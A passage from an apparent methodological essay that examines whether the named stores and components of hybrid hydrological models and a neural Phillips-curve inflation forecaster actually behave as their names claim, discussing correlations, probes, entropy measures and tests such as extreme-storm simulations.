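
Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the soil store with ERA5-Land, a gridded reconstruction of past land conditions. None of the models had trained on soil moisture.

| Model | Median correlation with ERA5-Land soil moisture |
|---|---|
| SHM, fixed parameters | 0.86 |
| SHM hybrid | 0.86 |
| NonSense hybrid | 0.85 |
| Single-bucket hybrid | 0.82 |

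The NonSense hybrid scored 0.85 with its stores in the wrong order, so the SHM hybrid's 0.86 is hardly evidence that the structure around its soil store is right. The score therefore supports the store's name less strongly than it appears to, although the researchers conclude that the model represents the soil's dynamics well. The network didn't improve the match, since SHM scored 0.86 without it.

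The article attributes the high scores of the altered models to rainfall and evaporation, which drive soil moisture and are also inputs to every model. Conservation of mass makes this link especially strong, because the bucket's contents on any day equal the previous day's contents plus rain, minus evaporation and outflow. If the forecast flow is about right, the bucket tracks the total water left in the catchment, whatever the network does with k. Both that total and soil moisture rise in wet periods and fall in dry ones.

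The referee objected that correlation is a weak measure for cyclic data. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues answered that they wanted to compare the dynamics of the two series, not their exact values, and asked whether another measure would suit this better. The objection is serious because two smooth yearly cycles a month apart have a correlation of 0.87, so a store that filled and dried out a month late every year could match the hybrid's score. One better measure would be to subtract each calendar day's average from both series and correlate what remains, so that a store that followed only the seasons would score about zero.

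ERA5-Land is also the output of a model, as the referee pointed out and the researchers accepted. Part of the agreement may therefore arise because both calculations start from British weather. The comparison used the soil layer between 28 and 100 cm because it gave the highest correlations for every model. This choice is fair for ranking the models, but it somewhat inflates all the scores. The results support the modest claim that the soil store follows the general wetness of the catchment.

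### Soil moisture in a network without stores

A network can also carry this information without any named stores. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, trained an LSTM to forecast river flow in 669 British catchments. Its inputs and training targets included neither soil moisture nor snow depth. They then fitted linear probes to predict ERA5-Land snow depth and soil moisture at four depths from the network's memory, using the same weights for all catchments.

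The probes achieved R² values above 0.8. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, who used the same test period, reported a median correlation for soil moisture of 0.9 for the probe and 0.86 for the soil store in their own hybrid model. This comparison favors the probe because it was trained on ERA5-Land and the soil store was not.

Lees and colleagues also ran two controls, shuffling the soil moisture and snow series between catchments and shifting them in time. The results indicated that the network's memory holds information specific to each place and time. Similar controls would have strengthened the hybrid study, where a store's correlation could come largely from the seasons.

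Lees and colleagues' probes support the claim that the LSTM holds information about soil moisture, but not their broader conclusion that LSTMs reproduce known hydrological processes.

This finding also raises a problem for hybrids. The network inside the SHM hybrid has nearly the same design and inputs as the one Lees and colleagues probed, so its memory probably contains soil moisture too. The network can pass that information on through any of the eight parameters, so soil wetness could affect the forecast without going through the soil store, which would violate exclusivity.

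### Stores that the network bypasses

The parameters were an early sign that the network was doing more than adjusting the water model. In one of the two catchments that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues plotted, the parameters mostly followed the seasons. In the other, where the network had raised the NSE from 0.73 to 0.90, most of them fluctuated from day to day. The researchers argue that the network was compensating for processes missing from the water model by varying the parameters, its only way to influence the forecast.

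*When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) examined newly trained versions of the same hybrids more closely. In one catchment, the network in the NonSense hybrid kept the baseflow store at an almost constant level, so the store no longer delayed the water. The network also made s_max track the amount of water in the soil, and because any water above s_max flows out at once, new water passed straight through. This left essentially a single store with a short delay.

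The SHM hybrid made similar changes in the same catchment. It stopped using its baseflow store and sent most of the water through fast flow. Its river flow forecasts still looked much like the ordinary SHM's, so a reader who compared only the forecasts would have thought the hybrid followed SHM's structure.

A store can therefore match outside measurements even if the forecast doesn't depend on it. On a day when the network sets s_max equal to s, the ratio s/s_max is 1 and all the incoming water leaves the soil, whether the soil holds 60 mm or 80 mm. The store's level then has no effect on that day's flow, even if it matches measured soil moisture perfectly. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues conclude that correlation with outside variables should not be the sole standard for judging hybrids. The equations are simple mechanisms of the kind that semantic alignment requires, but they don't guarantee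 that the forecast depends on the store either, because the network can set parameters that cancel their effect.

This doesn't show that the soil store is usually idle. In the 2024 study, the soil stores in the SHM hybrid and the ordinary SHM had a median correlation of 0.96, so the network may have changed that store's behavior only a little. But shared seasons and weather would also raise the correlation.

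An intervention would be more informative, and the hybrid is well suited to one. The network sets its parameters for the whole period before the water model runs, so editing a store doesn't change them. Suppose the soil holds 60 mm, s_max is 100 mm and β = 2. Adding 20 mm should raise the share of the next rainfall that leaves the soil from 36% to 64%. But if the network has set s_max to 60 mm, the model treats the store as already full rather than as soil with room for more water, so the extra 20 mm spills out immediately, even without rain.

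### Measuring how hard the network works

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues also propose a measure of how much the network has to compensate for the water model. If the water model were exactly right, constant parameters would be enough and the network would have almost nothing to do. They therefore measure how widely the network's internal values vary, using differential entropy,

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx,

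where p is the distribution of those values. A single value spread evenly over a range of width 1 has an entropy of 0. If the range shrinks to 0.1, the entropy falls to −2.3. Lower numbers mean less activity.

The first test of the measure used artificial river flow generated from a one-store model with three constant parameters. A network attached to that same water model recovered the three constants and had the lowest entropy. Water models with the wrong outflow rule or an unnecessary second store made the network keep changing the parameters, which raised its entropy. Entropy therefore differed between the versions even though all of them forecast almost perfectly. The artificial data contained no noise, which makes this an easy test.

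On the British data, the median entropy was −151 for the network alone, −128 for the NonSense hybrid, −113 for the SHM hybrid and −111 for the single-bucket hybrid. The network alone had the lowest entropy in 91% of the catchments, and the SHM hybrid in 8 of 671. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues conclude that these water models generally made the task harder for the network.

The NonSense result shows that a low score could easily mislead. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues attribute the result to the flexibility of the NonSense structure, which the network could easily rearrange. In the public review of their study, a referee similarly objected that low entropy may mean only that the network found a convenient way to match the river flow. The researchers accept in the article that someone also has to inspect the parameters.

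Another experiment supports the same conclusion. When the network could change only β and the other seven parameters stayed fixed, its entropy was higher, and therefore worse, than in the full hybrid, even though more of the original water model was kept. Entropy evidently measures how much the network does rather than how much of the named structure remains.

The comparison with the network alone has a further weakness, because differential entropy depends on scale. If a network's 64 internal values were all halved and the weights applied to them doubled, its forecasts would stay the same, but its entropy would drop by 64 × ln 2 ≈ 44, more than the gap of 40 between the network alone and the single-bucket hybrid. An LSTM can't be rescaled in exactly this way, but the network alone outputs river flow while the networks in the hybrids output parameters, so training could easily produce internal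 values on different scales. The plots of bypassed stores are stronger evidence that the names can fail to describe what the components do, though they come from very few catchments.

### Extreme storms

The referee also thought that judging a water model only by whether it helps predict river flow was too narrow, since many hydrologists want physical structure for other reasons. One reason is that a model with named stores produces more quantities that someone can check. *HydroTuring* (2026), a set of tests for hydrological models, includes a case study of an LSTM flood forecaster that reports only runoff and river discharge. Twenty-four of the tests could not determine whether the forecaster broke a physical law, because they required evaporation, storage or heat fluxes.

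One applicable test increased the rainfall to ten times the largest storm. Only 7% of the added rain appeared in the forecast flow, although a catchment whose soil holds 320 mm can't absorb 526 mm. The evaluation used the released model with mock inputs, so the operational system may behave differently. In a model with water stores, an analyst could at least check where the missing water went.

A hybrid that conserves mass can't lose water in this way, which may help it in severe floods. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* reports that hybrids performed about as well as an LSTM in most cases, but had slightly lower errors in the most extreme ones and could produce higher peaks. This is a good reason to use a hybrid, but it is little evidence for the names of SHM's five stores, because a single bucket also conserves mass.

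### An inflation forecaster named after its inputs

Economists have a harder time checking component names because some of the quantities they study can't be measured directly. The Phillips curve relates inflation to expected inflation and to the output gap, which is how far the economy is producing above or below what it can sustain. Philippe Goulet Coulombe's *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap* (2022) forecasts inflation with a network divided into "hemispheres". Each hemisphere processes its own group of economic series, and the forecast is the sum of their contributions. The hemisphere that receives indicators of economic activity is called the "output gap", and the one that receives data on prices and expectations is called "expectations". Training compares only the summed forecast with actual inflation.

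The names therefore come from the inputs, but training rewards any pattern in the activity data that helps predict inflation. Suppose those data include delivery times, and a blocked port delays shipments just before prices rise. The "output gap" component could then increase even if total demand hadn't changed.

Goulet Coulombe's network captured the 2021 rise in inflation on data outside its training sample. In its decomposition, the rise came first from expectations and then from an output gap that was strongly positive from late 2020. This output gap differs from conventional estimates, which Goulet Coulombe says is because the network uses other signs of a tight economy instead of GDP and unemployment. He also argues that traditional models badly underestimate the effect of economic activity on inflation.

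He may be right, but the comparison can't settle the question. Published output gaps are model estimates, so a mismatch could mean that either the component or the published estimate is wrong. If analysts treat agreement as confirmation and disagreement as a discovery, no result would count as evidence against the component's name.

The network also learns only the gap's contribution to inflation. A contribution of 2 percentage points could come from a gap of 4% with an effect of 0.5 per point, or a gap of 1% with an effect of 2 per point. Without a further assumption, researchers can compare the component's shape with published gaps, but not its size. As in NeuralProphet, the split between the parts is also uncertain, because activity and expectations often move together. The successful forecast for 2021 is evidence only for the total of their contributions.

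A better test would compare the component with data that the network never received and that a real output gap should predict, such as a survey asking firms whether they have spare capacity. If the component followed the survey more closely than published gaps do, including when inflation was steady, its name would have support from outside the inflation data.
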